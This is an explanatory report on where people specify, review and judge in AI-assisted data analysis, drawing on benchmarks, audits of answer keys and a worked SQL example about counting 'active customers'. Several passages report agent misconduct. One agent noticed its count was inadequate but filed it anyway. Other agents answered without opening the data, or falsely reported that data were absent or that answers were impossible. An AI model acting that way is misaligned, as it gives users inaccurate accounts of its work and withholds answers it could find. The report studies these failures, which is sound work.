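# Human specification, review and judgement in AI-assisted data work

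## Where can a person come into AI-assisted data work?

AI-assisted data work is the use of language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to find tables, write database queries, run statistics and draft reports. Analysts used to do all of this by hand. The first chatbots could write code, but analysts had to run it themselves. In newer systems the model runs the code too. A *data agent* is a language model that works through a data task in steps, using tools to search tables, run code and read the results.

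Large companies already rely on AI agents to answer questions about their data. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber's agent handles more than 1.2 million queries a month. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that OpenAI employees in finance, sales and research use to query about 70,000 datasets. People still take part in this work, but where they do so is now a choice. The options are easiest to see by following a single request from start to finish.

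### One request, eight stages

"How many active customers did we have last quarter, and should we cut the discount?" Suppose the sales director of an online shop types that into a chat window. Eight stages lie between the sentence and an action: framing the question, finding data, establishing provenance, cleaning and joining, analysis, checking, interpretation, and decision. (Other divisions would do. The British Government Analysis Function, in *The AQuA Book* (2025), its guidance on good analysis for government, uses four broader stages, which the Government Actuary's Department (GAD), in *How we wrote the AQuA book* (2025), lists as engagement and scoping; design; analysis; and delivery, communication and sign-off.)

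Framing comes first because the request is incomplete. "Active" could mean people who bought something or people who only logged in, and the count depends on which is chosen. The director also doesn't say what the discount is for. OpenAI's agent asks a clarifying question when instructions are vague. If nobody replies, it uses a default. For example, when asked about business growth with no dates, it may assume the last seven or thirty days. This lets the work continue, but the agent returns a number even if nobody has settled what the question meant.

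Finding the right data is hard in a company with thousands of tables. One OpenAI employee complained to Xu and colleagues of near-identical tables, some of which included logged-out users and some of which didn't. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* that the engineers who built the agent eventually added a warning to its instructions to check more sources and make sure it had the right table before producing any data.

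*Provenance* is the record of where data came from, who produced them, how, and under what terms. The shop's customer table might come from the billing system or from a list bought from a marketing firm, and either might have gaps. When use of one ChatGPT feature seemed to dip in December 2025, OpenAI's agent attributed the dip to a logging fault from mid-November that had left usage undercounted. An analyst who trusted the usage data without checking their provenance might have looked for reasons customers were unhappy.

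Cleaning and joining means removing duplicates and test accounts, then matching records of the same customer across systems. Ma and colleagues interviewed six enterprises that were building data agents and heard that identifiers often differ between databases. For example, the same book might be "bid_123" in one and "bref_123" in another. Analysis then produces the count and some comparison of customers who had the discount with those who didn't. Checking means testing those figures, perhaps against the finance department's. At interpretation, someone has to judge whether the discount brought customers in or just rewarded people who would have bought anyway. Finally, the director decides whether to cut or keep the discount.

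These stages don't always happen in order. A failed check can send the work back to the choice of table, and an agent may run several stages within the same few minutes. The two halves of the request also differ in how far they can be marked right or wrong. The count has a right answer once somebody has fixed the definitions. Ma and colleagues left questions like "why are my sales going down?" out of their test of data agents because they have no single stable answer to mark against, and "should we cut the discount?" is even further from having one.

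### How a data agent works

Wang and Liu, in *Understanding Agentic AI Systems for Data Analysis*, define an agent as an entity built on a language model that can decide its next action based on its goals, the results so far and the tools available. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database connection or a Python interpreter. One of the agents that Ma and colleagues tested had only four tools, which let it list the databases, query a database, run Python code and return an answer.

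The language model only produces text. When that text is a request to use a tool, the program around the model (the harness) runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes its next step. For the shop, the agent might draft a plan, list the tables, look at the column names and a few rows, write a query, rewrite it because the result includes test accounts, and answer in a paragraph of English. The log of these steps, with the code and intermediate outputs, is the *trace*.

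Much of the appeal of these agents is that they revise their own work. If a query returns no rows because of a bad join or filter, OpenAI's agent looks for the cause, changes its approach and tries again, which users used to do themselves. This can take many steps. The three agents that Ma and colleagues tested averaged between 13 and 30 tool calls per question, and one of them averaged 159 on its hardest question.

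In Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, the whole arrangement fits on one line:

$$A: (T, D, E, M) \to O$$

The agent *A* takes a task *T*, raw data *D*, an environment *E* of databases and tools, and one or more language models *M*, and produces an output *O*. The formula doesn't include a person, but people can contribute to *T* and *D*, interrupt the agent while it works, or intervene after it produces *O* and before anyone acts on it.

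### Why code that runs can still give a wrong answer

A database returns an error message if a query names a column that doesn't exist, but not if a valid query computes the wrong thing. Data work is unusually prone to such *silent errors*, which are wrong results with no error message or other visible sign. Xu and colleagues list many-to-many joins and unhandled missing values among the common faults that "silently invalidate results".

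The join can inflate totals. Suppose a customer of the shop has placed four orders of £50 and sent three messages to the help desk. If the agent joins orders to messages by customer, each order pairs with each message, which makes twelve rows. Adding up the order column then gives £600, although the customer spent £200. The missing values can cause a worse error. Most customers have no discount code, so that field is empty. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, a filter for "code is not SPRING" drops every row with an empty code, because comparing anything with an empty value yields "unknown". An agent that uses this filter to find everyone outside the spring promotion therefore misses most of them.

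Ma and colleagues found errors of this sort in their agents' traces. One plan averaged the books' average ratings when the question required the average of all the reviews. If one book has a single five-star review and another has 99 reviews averaging three stars, the plan's method gives 4.0, while the correct average is 3.02. In a set of cancer records, a search pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and mislabelled patients' sex.

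An agent that checks its own intermediate results can notice when a query returns zero rows, but it may miss a wrong total of £600 because the figure looks plausible. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems work in chains of processing, where an error can spread and grow unnoticed, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually affects only one reply. The sales director who reads the final paragraph about the discount sees no sign of the faulty join several steps earlier.

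### Specification, review and judgement

A person can contribute specification, review and judgement. *Specification* is everything a person states about what they want: the question, definitions, data to use, exclusions, purpose and form of the answer. It does not have to list the steps, and Xu and colleagues found that highly prescriptive instructions made their agent's results worse. *Review* is checking a specification, code or output for errors. *Judgement* is a choice between defensible options that the data cannot settle, such as how much profit the shop should give up to keep customers who only buy at a discount.

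British government analysts split similar duties between people. The AQuA Book's *Definitions and concepts* names a commissioner, an analyst, an assurer and an approver. In an AI-assisted version, the agent does much of the analyst's work. The commissioner still specifies, the assurer still reviews, and the approver gives the *sign-off*, the act by which a named person accepts responsibility for a result or decision. No single role is responsible for judgement. In practice, the analyst used to make many small judgements without asking anybody, such as how to treat an odd customer record, and an agent now makes many of them.

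### Before, during or after

The same person can also come in at different moments. They can approve each action before the agent takes it, supervise the agent as it works and stop or redirect it if needed, or decide whether to sign off on the finished result.

Approving every action gives the tightest control in theory, but at 30 tool calls per question it means 30 approvals. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. New users switched approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping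 in when something goes wrong.

That seems plausible for programming, which makes up most of the data, but it may apply less well to data work. Supervisors step in when they notice a problem. A broken program often fails visibly, whereas nothing about the £600 total would prompt them to check it. An interruption rate also doesn't measure whether users interrupted when it mattered.

Sign-off can happen without anyone looking at the work. The AQuA Book's *Delivery, communication and sign-off* guards against this by having the approver give the analyst evidence of proper review and formal approval, such as notes from the board meeting where the decision was made. The level of formality should be proportionate to the analysis.

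People often use "human in the loop" for all of this, but the phrase is too broad. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reserves it for people who are an active part of the system's operating cycle. It uses "on the loop" for supervisors who intervene only when necessary, and "in command" for people who decide what the system does at a high level. The European Commission's ethics guidelines define "in the loop" more strictly, as being able to intervene in every decision cycle, which is often impossible or undesirable, according to the law firm Kramer Levin in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Sign-off at the end doesn't fit neatly under any of these terms.

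Zhu and colleagues offer a finer scale, modelled on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Its levels depend on who lays out the steps (the pipeline) and who carries them out.

| Level | Who lays out the steps | Who carries them out | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Everything |
| L1 | Person | Person, with suggestions from the agent | Runs and verifies what the agent proposes |
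| L2 | Person | Agent | Designs and manages the pipeline |
| L3 | Agent | Agent | Supervises |
| L4 | Agent, which also finds the problems to work on | Agent | Receives the results |
| L5 | Agent, which also invents new methods | Agent | Nothing |

At L2 an analyst at the shop would decide that the job needs a customer table, a clean-up and a comparison, and give each task to the system. At L3 the director's sentence would be enough instruction. Zhu and colleagues place many recent systems at L2 and find none that fully reaches L3, though several come close in narrower settings. L4 and L5 are visions of future systems.

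The scale is useful for describing who does the work, but less useful for describing who is accountable for it, because it shifts both to the agent together. Luo and colleagues write that "primary responsibility" shifts to the agent at L3, even though people still review its plans and outcomes. For existing near-L3 systems, Zhu and colleagues place accountability with the people and the design process around the agent, partly because the agents cannot yet reliably justify their errors. On that view, an agent could take on responsibility if it became dependable enough.

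*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developers require it to consult someone before every action. This is the more useful idea for the shop, where a flawless agent might still have no authority to change prices.

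### Three reasons a step may need a person

A step may need a person because the model does it unreliably. This applies to cleaning and joining data, analysis, and much of checking. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the best agent got only 57% of questions right at the first attempt. The number of such steps can shrink as models improve, so any list of them should carry a date. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and they are again about programming.

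The information may also exist only in people's heads. A better model does not directly help with that, since it cannot read what nobody recorded. But some information that is missing from the data is recorded elsewhere. Ma and colleagues give the example of stock volatility, which an analyst must compute from prices adjusted for splits and dividends. The tables don't explain that, but finance textbooks do, so a model may well have learned it. OpenAI's agent gets some of the meaning of a table from the program code that fills it, and more from descriptions that experts wrote. In one case it could not filter for a particular experiment until it had the exact text string to match, which it then kept in memory. Once a person has supplied such information and it is written down, nobody needs to supply it again, at least until the note goes out of date. The purpose of the shop's discount, however,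 may never have been written down, and the director may not have decided on one.

These two reasons are hard to tell apart in practice. The most common reason people interrupted Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply "missing technical context or corrections", which covers both what the agent could not have known and what it got wrong.

The remaining reason is that someone must have the authority to take the step and must answer for it. The decision on the discount is the obvious case, and accepting the terms on which the shop may use a bought-in customer list is another. If an agent gave better advice on prices than the director, the shop would have a good reason to follow it, but would still need to look to its own rules, its contracts or the law to establish who may commit its money and who takes the blame for a loss. The person who answers for the decision doesn't also have to check the joins.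 The director could sign for the result and leave the checking to an analyst or to other software, provided that the checking works.

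## How much of the work do models do correctly on their own?

How much an analyst has to check depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. The most widely cited evidence comes from *text-to-SQL* benchmarks, which are sets of plain-English questions about databases. Each question comes with a database and a reference query that an annotator wrote and believed to be correct. The system being tested writes its own query, and a script runs both and compares the results.

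Models look close to solving these benchmarks. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and its answers can run to over 100 lines of SQL. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on Spider 2.0's 547-question Snow version rose from 23.8% at release to 96.7% on 24 September 2026. On BIRD, an older benchmark with more than 12,000 questions, data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, according to *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. The best model score on BIRD rose from 71.83% in July 2024 to 82.4% by September 2026.

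These scores measure whole systems, of which the model is only one part. On an earlier version of the Spider leaderboard, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25.78% in XLANG Lab's own harness, 38.39% in a harness from Chat2DB and 61.43% in one from the Chinese company Meituan. So part of the rise in scores came from engineering around the model.

### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark of this kind can only measure agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked the keys of two benchmarks. They built an agent that ran test queries against each database and flagged anything suspicious. Two people independently judged each flagged case, and the whole team of four settled disagreements. They then searched by hand for repeats of the errors they had found. They found faults in 263 of the 498 examples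 (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. In Spider 2.0-Snow, they could check only the 121 examples with public queries, and 76 of those (62.8%) were faulty.

The count of faulty examples includes those with ambiguous questions, 78 in BIRD and 18 in Spider, so not every faulty example has a wrong query. An example can also have several faults. The most common fault in both benchmarks was that the annotator had misunderstood the data or how the tables are related, which occurred in about 58% of the faulty examples.

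Many of the mistakes are ordinary. One Spider key swapped longitude and latitude, which moved a request for weather in the Persian Gulf to north-western Ukraine. Four others treated an end date as midnight at the start of that day, which lost the last day's records. Another four counted duplicate rows after a join or a similar operation, much like the shop's £600 total. In BIRD, the annotators marked the column that distinguished schools from school districts as "unuseful", then wrote queries about schools that ignored it. People made all these silent errors, and those in BIRD had passed double annotation and expert review.

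To see how much the faults mattered, Jin and Zhu drew 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. In 12 cases, CHESS's answer went from being marked wrong to being marked right when only the answer key's query had changed, and in 11 of them its original query already matched the corrected one. A weaker system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost marks partly because two of its answers had the same counting mistake as the old key. With 100 questions, each answer is worth a full percentage point, so small changes in ranking mean little, but CHESS's 19-point gain is large.

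The audit doesn't directly discredit the 96.7% figure, because Jin and Zhu used the August version of the answer keys, which XLANG Lab updated on 29 October 2025. They also checked only the 121 examples with public queries, which are not a random sample. On BIRD, people could hardly have matched the key 93% of the time if half of it were wrong, unless they made the annotators' mistakes too. The likelier explanation may be that BIRD's hidden test set, which the audit didn't cover, has fewer errors.

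Another reason for caution is that builders can adjust their systems to match the expected results, which XLANG Lab released for all its questions in December 2024 so that builders could test their own systems. In the audited version, seven questions accepted only answers with quotation marks removed. This rule wasn't stated in the questions, so a system could pass them only by learning the answer key's conventions.

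The rise from 23.8% on an unchanged set of questions is too large for corrected answer keys alone to explain. It is good evidence that current systems can navigate a large database and write long queries that run, but weak evidence of how many of a sales director's questions they would answer correctly.

### Questions that span several databases

The shop's question might need records from a billing system, a customer database and a folder of help-desk messages. Ma and colleagues' benchmark is closer to that, because every question draws on at least two databases. EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL's *Data Agent Benchmark* describes its first public version, which had 54 questions. The best agent's first-attempt score of 57% comes from a later revision with 104 questions. That agent ran on GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's latest model.

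Ma and colleagues ran each agent five times on every question. GPT-5.5 got at least one of its five attempts right on 70% of questions, well above its first-attempt score, so on some questions its correctness varies between attempts even with the same data. A user who asks only once can't tell whether they got a correct attempt. None of the three agents solved any of the patent questions, where dates appear in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019" and the agents' search patterns missed some of them.

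The scoring is also lenient in that it passes any answer that contains the correct value, even if the answer includes wrong statements.

Ma and colleagues attribute 57% of the wrong answers to faulty implementation, 31% to a faulty plan and 11% to choosing the wrong data. A language model assigned these labels, and a human reviewer fully agreed with it on 20 of 30 cases, so the ranking of causes is more reliable than the exact shares. Warning the agents about known faults in the data made little difference. GPT-5.5 scored 57% with the warnings and 58% without them. In one case, an agent had the correct answer but replaced it with a wrong one after reading a warning about damaged identifiers that didn't apply to the question.

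Other tests of the same generation of models gave similar results. On *DSAgentBench*, a set of 275 data-science tasks that agents carry out in a real computer environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the 15 models tested, with 56.7%.

### A simulated delivery company

Tomitsuka and colleagues at TextQL, which sells data agents, avoid the problem of wrong answer keys by using a simulated company in their benchmark. The company is a food delivery platform in New York City in 2024, with 81 million orders. They matched its economics to figures that real platforms must report to the city. Because they built the simulator, they know facts that no real company would know for certain, such as which couriers stole food.

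The agent doesn't see those facts. It gets a *data warehouse*, a company's store of records for analysis, with 235 tables and about 7.5 billion rows. It analyzes the data in Python and then files an action, such as banning a list of accounts, forecasting next month's costs, dividing a budget, or publishing a table for a dashboard. The grader calculates what that action would have done in the simulated world. For a list of bans, it adds up the fraud losses prevented, including fraud the platform never detected, and subtracts the revenue lost from honest customers. Each of the 210 tasks has a reference solution that uses only the warehouse, so the agent has enough data to solve it.

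A model counts as solving a task if it scores at least 95 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 14 models, solved 34.8% of tasks and averaged 59.5 points. Performance varies a great deal with the kind of work, as the table shows. Each model is shown at the highest reasoning effort tested, and the five right-hand columns are average scores.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average score | Finance | Dashboards | Compliance | Fraud | Forecasting |
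|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 59.5 | 90.0 | 84.6 | 81.6 | 66.1 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6% | 51.8 | 75.6 | 54.1 | 86.9 | 62.5 | 34.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 51.8 | 85.8 | 71.0 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | 49.5 | 87.1 | 63.4 | 82.8 | 47.6 | 38.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.3% | 28.4 | 73.3 | 18.8 | 81.0 | 33.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.4% | 5.5 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 9.3 | 0.4 |

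The 34.8% probably understates Opus's ability. On one forecasting task, the benchmark's reference solution scores 94, which would not count as solved, though a forecast that good would be useful to a finance department. A strict threshold makes more sense for figures about the past, such as the number of customers last quarter, and the best models do fairly well on those. But an average of 90 in finance could still include a few badly wrong figures among many correct ones.

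### Two wrong counts

One of the failed tasks resembles the shop's question about discounts. A marketing team wants to know whether each discount offer paid for itself, with separate results for members of the platform's subscription scheme and non-members. The agent must work out who was a member when each offer went out.

The start and end dates in the table of membership contracts, the obvious source for membership status, can show a customer as a member after their benefits have ended. When a member's card fails, the benefits last seven more days, but the contract stays on the books until someone cancels it weeks later. Suppose a card fails on 1 March, an offer goes out on 15 March, and the contract ends on 29 March. The contract dates show the customer as a member on the day of the offer, although the billing history shows that they stopped being one a week earlier.

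Twenty-four of the failing runs used the contract dates. Seven of those got every other figure right to within a few dollars, which makes the mistake especially hard to spot from the finished table. Only three runs published a correct table, one each from Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. All three reconstructed membership from the billing history and checked it against orders on which the platform had applied a member benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol also used the contract dates at first, then started again after finding 1,057 orders that its rule assigned to members but that had received no benefit.

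The other task is to find a simpler quantity, the number of location reports that couriers' phones send each month, which the platform needs to plan capacity for the service that receives them. While a courier waits for work, the app sends a report every half hour, but the warehouse keeps only one an hour. If a courier waits for three hours, the phone sends six reports and the table has three. Counting the rows gives the exact number of reports the warehouse kept, rather than the number the phones sent.

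Of 47 completed runs, 46 got all twelve monthly counts wrong, even though the grader allowed an error of 1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only model to add the missing reports. GPT-6 Astra's run is perhaps more worrying than the runs that overlooked the gap, because the model detected it and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but filed the count anyway.

Of the dashboard tables that had the required structure, 66.9% scored zero on their values. A check of only the columns and formats would have passed all of these tables.

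### Overconfident forecasts

Forecasting tasks in Argo-Bench require a single figure and an 80% interval, which is a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. Across 4,553 forecasts by all the models tested, the intervals contained the true value only 44.8% of the time.

The scoring did not encourage overconfidence, since it rewards an interval that reflects the model's actual uncertainty more than one that is too narrow, except at the bottom of the scale, where the score cannot fall further. The figure combines strong and weak models, so it may make the best ones look worse than they are. Still, it suggests that a manager who plans for the worst case in an agent's range should allow for something worse.

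Low scores in forecasting don't always mean large errors, though. In one group of forecasts of couriers' base pay, the typical error was only 1.57%, which a business might be happy with. These forecasts scored an average of 84.7 against one reference forecast and 6.0 against a stricter one.

### How far to trust Argo-Bench

TextQL has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models struggle with company data. It has released the tasks, the agent and one version of the warehouse, so other people can repeat the procedure. But they can't inspect the simulator or the graders, which TextQL withholds to stop models from memorising answers. Grading by consequences also depends on the simulator's assumptions about those consequences. Tomitsuka and colleagues say that the membership scheme in particular rests on weak evidence. The seven-day grace period may be unrealistic, but it is fairly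 common for two records to disagree about who counts as a customer.

On Argo-Bench, each model attempted each task once at each level of effort. Ma and colleagues' five attempts show how much results can vary between runs, so a gap of a few points between two models may be due to chance. Opus leads the next three models by 8 to 10 points. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. They rose sharply on a set of tasks about courier bonuses when the prompt included the purpose of the bonuses, and Tomitsuka and colleagues judged one prompt to be underspecified.

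The warehouse is also unusually tidy, with no abandoned tables that overlap with current ones and no figures that fail to match across tables. The consultants who helped to design it said this was the biggest difference from their customers' systems, and OpenAI's staff complained of that kind of clutter. The tidiness makes the agents' work easier than it would be in a real company. But a real company often has written definitions and colleagues who know the data, and the agents in Argo-Bench had neither, which makes their work harder. Tomitsuka and colleagues don't claim to estimate how agents would perform in a real company, and the benchmark is better evidence about the ways good agents fail than about how often they do.

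### Agents that answer without looking

Unlike the agents that misread the membership contracts, some agents don't examine the data. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), Sourati, Liu and colleagues, mostly at Oracle, tested seven models on 1,514 tasks from five existing benchmarks. The tasks involved files, databases, documents and sometimes the web. Every model had the same tools and was told to compute its answers from the data.

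The models fell into three groups. *Investigators* (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) nearly always used their tools and continued until they had an answer. *Premature answerers* (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) replied without opening anything on 54% and 24% of tasks, respectively. *Early stoppers* (Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model GLM-4.7-Flash) looked, but in about 15% of runs they stopped and reported that there was no relevant data. They were usually wrong, since at least one investigator solved 80% of the tasks they abandoned.

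Agents answered correctly in 7% of runs when they used no tools and in 44% when they used a tool before answering. This gap overstates the benefit of using tools, because the agents chose when to use them and the strongest models almost always did. But the pattern also holds within one model. On KramaBench, a benchmark of messy data files, GPT-5.5 was right 46% of the time when it used a tool and 19% when it didn't.

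When Sourati and colleagues tried to force GPT-5.5 to look, it ran a single action and then repeated its earlier answer. More reasoning also made little difference for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4's reasoning was off by default, and switching it on raised the model's KramaBench accuracy from 37% to 72%.

These groups probably describe a model in a particular setup more than the model itself. In Ma and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own harness, averaged about 13 tool calls per question and came first of three. GPT-5.4 is also borderline, and one way of grouping the data puts it with the investigators. A company can better tell which kind of agent it has by reading some of the agent's traces than by looking up the model's name.

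The investigators did well, with Opus scoring 82% on KramaBench, above the 77% that Sourati and colleagues cite for people. On their hardest benchmarks, the three models still failed between a third and half of the time. Most of the values investigators gave were *traceable*, meaning they appeared in the output of a tool the agent had run. The agent had not made these values up, but they could still be wrong. When an investigator gave a wrong value, the right one was also in its tool output about a third of the time. For example, when asked for a region's research intensity, Opus reported an average already stored in the data, although its own calculation from the totals had given the correct figure.

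When the agents did look, the most common cause of a wrong value was choosing the wrong subset of the data (40.5%), while computation accounted for only 9.1%. Ma and colleagues attributed only 11% of wrong answers to data selection. The figures may differ because the two studies categorize errors differently, and because Ma and colleagues deliberately buried values in free text, which gives an agent more chances to write faulty code. Both studies also relied mainly on language models to label the errors. Neither suggests that arithmetic is a major source of error.

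### Adding a data description, a planner or a verifier

Better support around the model might fix these problems without a person, and Sourati and colleagues tested two popular kinds. The first is a *semantic layer*, a written description of an organisation's tables, joins and metric definitions that people and models consult. In this study a model wrote it from the data alone. The second splits the work among agents. A planner divides the question into parts, specialists do the parts, and a verifier accepts each result or sends it back. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the cost without that support.

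| Group | Average accuracy without support | Semantic layer | Planner and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 61% to 70% | −0.4 points, 1.9 times the cost | −5.0 points, 1.7 times the cost |
| Premature answerers | 21% | +3.0 points, 1.4 times the cost | +22.8 points, 4 times the cost |
| Early stoppers | 15% to 25% | +4.6 points, 1.1 times the cost | +1.8 points, 2.3 times the cost |

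The planner helped the premature answerers by requiring evidence, which the specialists then had to find. The semantic layer helped the early stoppers by showing them that the data existed and where to find them. The investigators already looked for evidence and located data unprompted, and neither kind of support raised their accuracy.

Some investigators relied on the description instead of looking at the data. With the semantic layer, Opus stopped using tools in 73 runs where it had used them before, and started using them in only 11. In the runs where investigators stopped looking at the data, accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. Sourati and colleagues examined 100 answers that had gone from right to wrong. The layer had misled the agent in only 2 of them, while in 25 the agent had stopped checking. In their example, an agent that reads about a price column in the description of a sales table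 may use it straight away, whereas one that opens the table would notice a second column with discounted prices.

Written definitions may still be useful to strong models. A description that a model writes from the data can't contain anything the data lack, such as the finance department's definition of an active customer. A person could include that information, but this study doesn't measure how much it would help.

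A third technique, *compaction*, replaces the agent's growing history with a short working memory that it rewrites after each step. Compaction changed accuracy by two points or less on average. It also made some agents check the same result repeatedly. GPT-5.5 found one answer within nine calls and then used about 300 more actions to verify it.

Extra checking by the same kind of model doesn't reliably catch mistakes either. The verifier approved 87% of the investigators' wrong answers. It also made the opposite kind of error. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, correctly answered a question about fraud reports in four calls, but with the planner and verifier it rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as unsuitable evidence and reported after 41 calls that the answer was impossible to determine. On underspecified questions, investigators stated their assumptions in 23% of runs without the planner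 and verifier, but in only 8% with them. Adding the planner and verifier also raised investigators' scores for following the expected steps by 11 points, so a trace that looks more thorough can lead to a worse answer.

By a rough calculation, the verifier's approval is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose 35 of an agent's 100 answers are wrong, which is about the investigators' rate. A verifier that approves 87% of wrong answers would approve about 30 of them. Even if it also approved all 65 correct answers, 32% of the approved answers would be wrong, compared with 35% before any checking. If the sales director saw "verified" beside the count of active customers, she would have almost no more reason to believe it than without the label.

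## What must a person specify before the work starts?

The sales director's question about active customers and the discount is an *underspecified request*, meaning it has several plausible readings that give different results. A table small enough to count by hand makes the differences easy to see.

### Eight counts from one question

Suppose the director asks her question on 5 October 2026. The shop has ten customers, and its log (a table called "events") holds eleven events since the start of May. Customers can order without logging in, and only Gus logged in before ordering.

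| Customer | Kind | Day | Refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | order | 6 May | 0 |
| Bea | order | 19 June | 1 |
| Cai | order | 8 July | 0 |
| Dee | login | 15 July | 0 |
| Eli | order | 4 August | 0 |
| Fay | order | 21 August | 1 |
| Gus | login | 2 September | 0 |
| Gus | order | 2 September | 1 |
| Hal | login | 9 September | 0 |
| Ida | login | 14 September | 0 |
| Jon | login | 28 September | 0 |

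"Active" could mean customers who ordered, or customers who either ordered or logged in. "Last quarter" could mean the last calendar quarter, July to September, or the last complete quarter of the financial year. This shop's financial year starts on 1 February, so that would be May to July. An order that the shop later refunded might count or might not. Two readings of each make eight queries. They all begin with the same line, which counts each customer once:

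```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM events WHERE ...
```

Only the conditions after WHERE differ.

| Conditions | Customers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| `kind = 'order' AND day BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'` | Cai, Eli, Fay, Gus | 4 |
| `kind = 'order' AND day BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30' AND refunded = 0` | Cai, Eli | 2 |
| `kind IN ('order','login') AND day BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'` | Cai, Dee, Eli, Fay, Gus, Hal, Ida, Jon | 8 |
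| `kind IN ('order','login') AND day BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30' AND refunded = 0` | Cai, Dee, Eli, Gus, Hal, Ida, Jon | 7 |
| `kind = 'order' AND day BETWEEN '2026-05-01' AND '2026-07-31'` | Ali, Bea, Cai | 3 |
| `kind = 'order' AND day BETWEEN '2026-05-01' AND '2026-07-31' AND refunded = 0` | Ali, Cai | 2 |
| `kind IN ('order','login') AND day BETWEEN '2026-05-01' AND '2026-07-31'` | Ali, Bea, Cai, Dee | 4 |
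| `kind IN ('order','login') AND day BETWEEN '2026-05-01' AND '2026-07-31' AND refunded = 0` | Ali, Cai, Dee | 3 |

The counts range from 2 to 8, and every query runs without error and answers the director's sentence. The size of the gap comes from invented data, but a real shop could also have a large gap if many more people browse than buy.

Two readings of a request can also give the same count but include different customers. Counting only orders that the shop didn't refund gives 2 for both the calendar and financial quarters, but the customers are Cai and Eli in one and Ali and Cai in the other. A director who meant the financial quarter but got the calendar one would see the right number, and might then send a survey to the wrong people.

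The eight queries don't cover every reading. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) points out that "last year" can depend on today's date, the financial year or the dates in the data. If the shop's log had stopped in June, an agent might take "last quarter" to mean April to June.

### What the data can settle

An agent can find out some of this without asking. It can look up whether the log covers September, whether the table marks refunds, and how many refunds there were. It can also run a query both ways to see whether the choice matters. If the shop refunded nothing last quarter, nobody needs to decide how to treat refunds. The financial calendar is probably in a finance document, but that only shows what the finance team means by a quarter.

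An agent can sometimes recover a definition from the data. Tomitsuka and colleagues report that in the membership task from Argo-Bench, the simulated delivery company, Claude Opus 5.5 found the seven-day grace period by sorting orders by the number of days since the customer's last failed charge. Every order in the first seven days carried a member benefit, and none did from the eighth day on. Opus could find the rule because the company's software had already applied it to the orders. No software has applied the director's idea of "active", so there is no similar pattern to find.

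Another Argo-Bench task asked how many orders had been turned away because kitchens were full. For January, 27 of 47 runs returned 12,580 orders and the other 20 returned 1,531, but the correct answer was 5,811. The correct count covered orders that the platform itself refused, not those a restaurant rejected on its tablet. In one run, Opus found the platform's refusal code and decided not to use it. When the prompt specified which event to count, 18 of 47 runs passed, up from none. The original prompt was the one that Tomitsuka and colleagues judged to be underspecified. All 27 runs that returned 12,580 had misread the question, so getting the same number twice is poor evidence that an agent has understood it.

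Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, argue that users often leave gaps on purpose because they expect the system to fill them. A user who asks for the highest mountain means the highest in the world. A user who asks about the relationship between two columns leaves the choice of correlation measure open. But if a user asks "What is the average temperature?" without naming a place, there is no convention for choosing one. On this account, a system may fill a gap by convention or by a reasonable choice if it discloses what it chose, but it has to ask the user which place they mean.

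"Active" doesn't fit this scheme well. It has only a few reasonable meanings, so an agent could pick one and state its choice. But the count for the calendar quarter is either 4 or 8, depending on whether "active" is defined by orders or logins. A better rule for the shop might be for the agent to run each reasonable reading and ask which one is meant if the answers differ materially.

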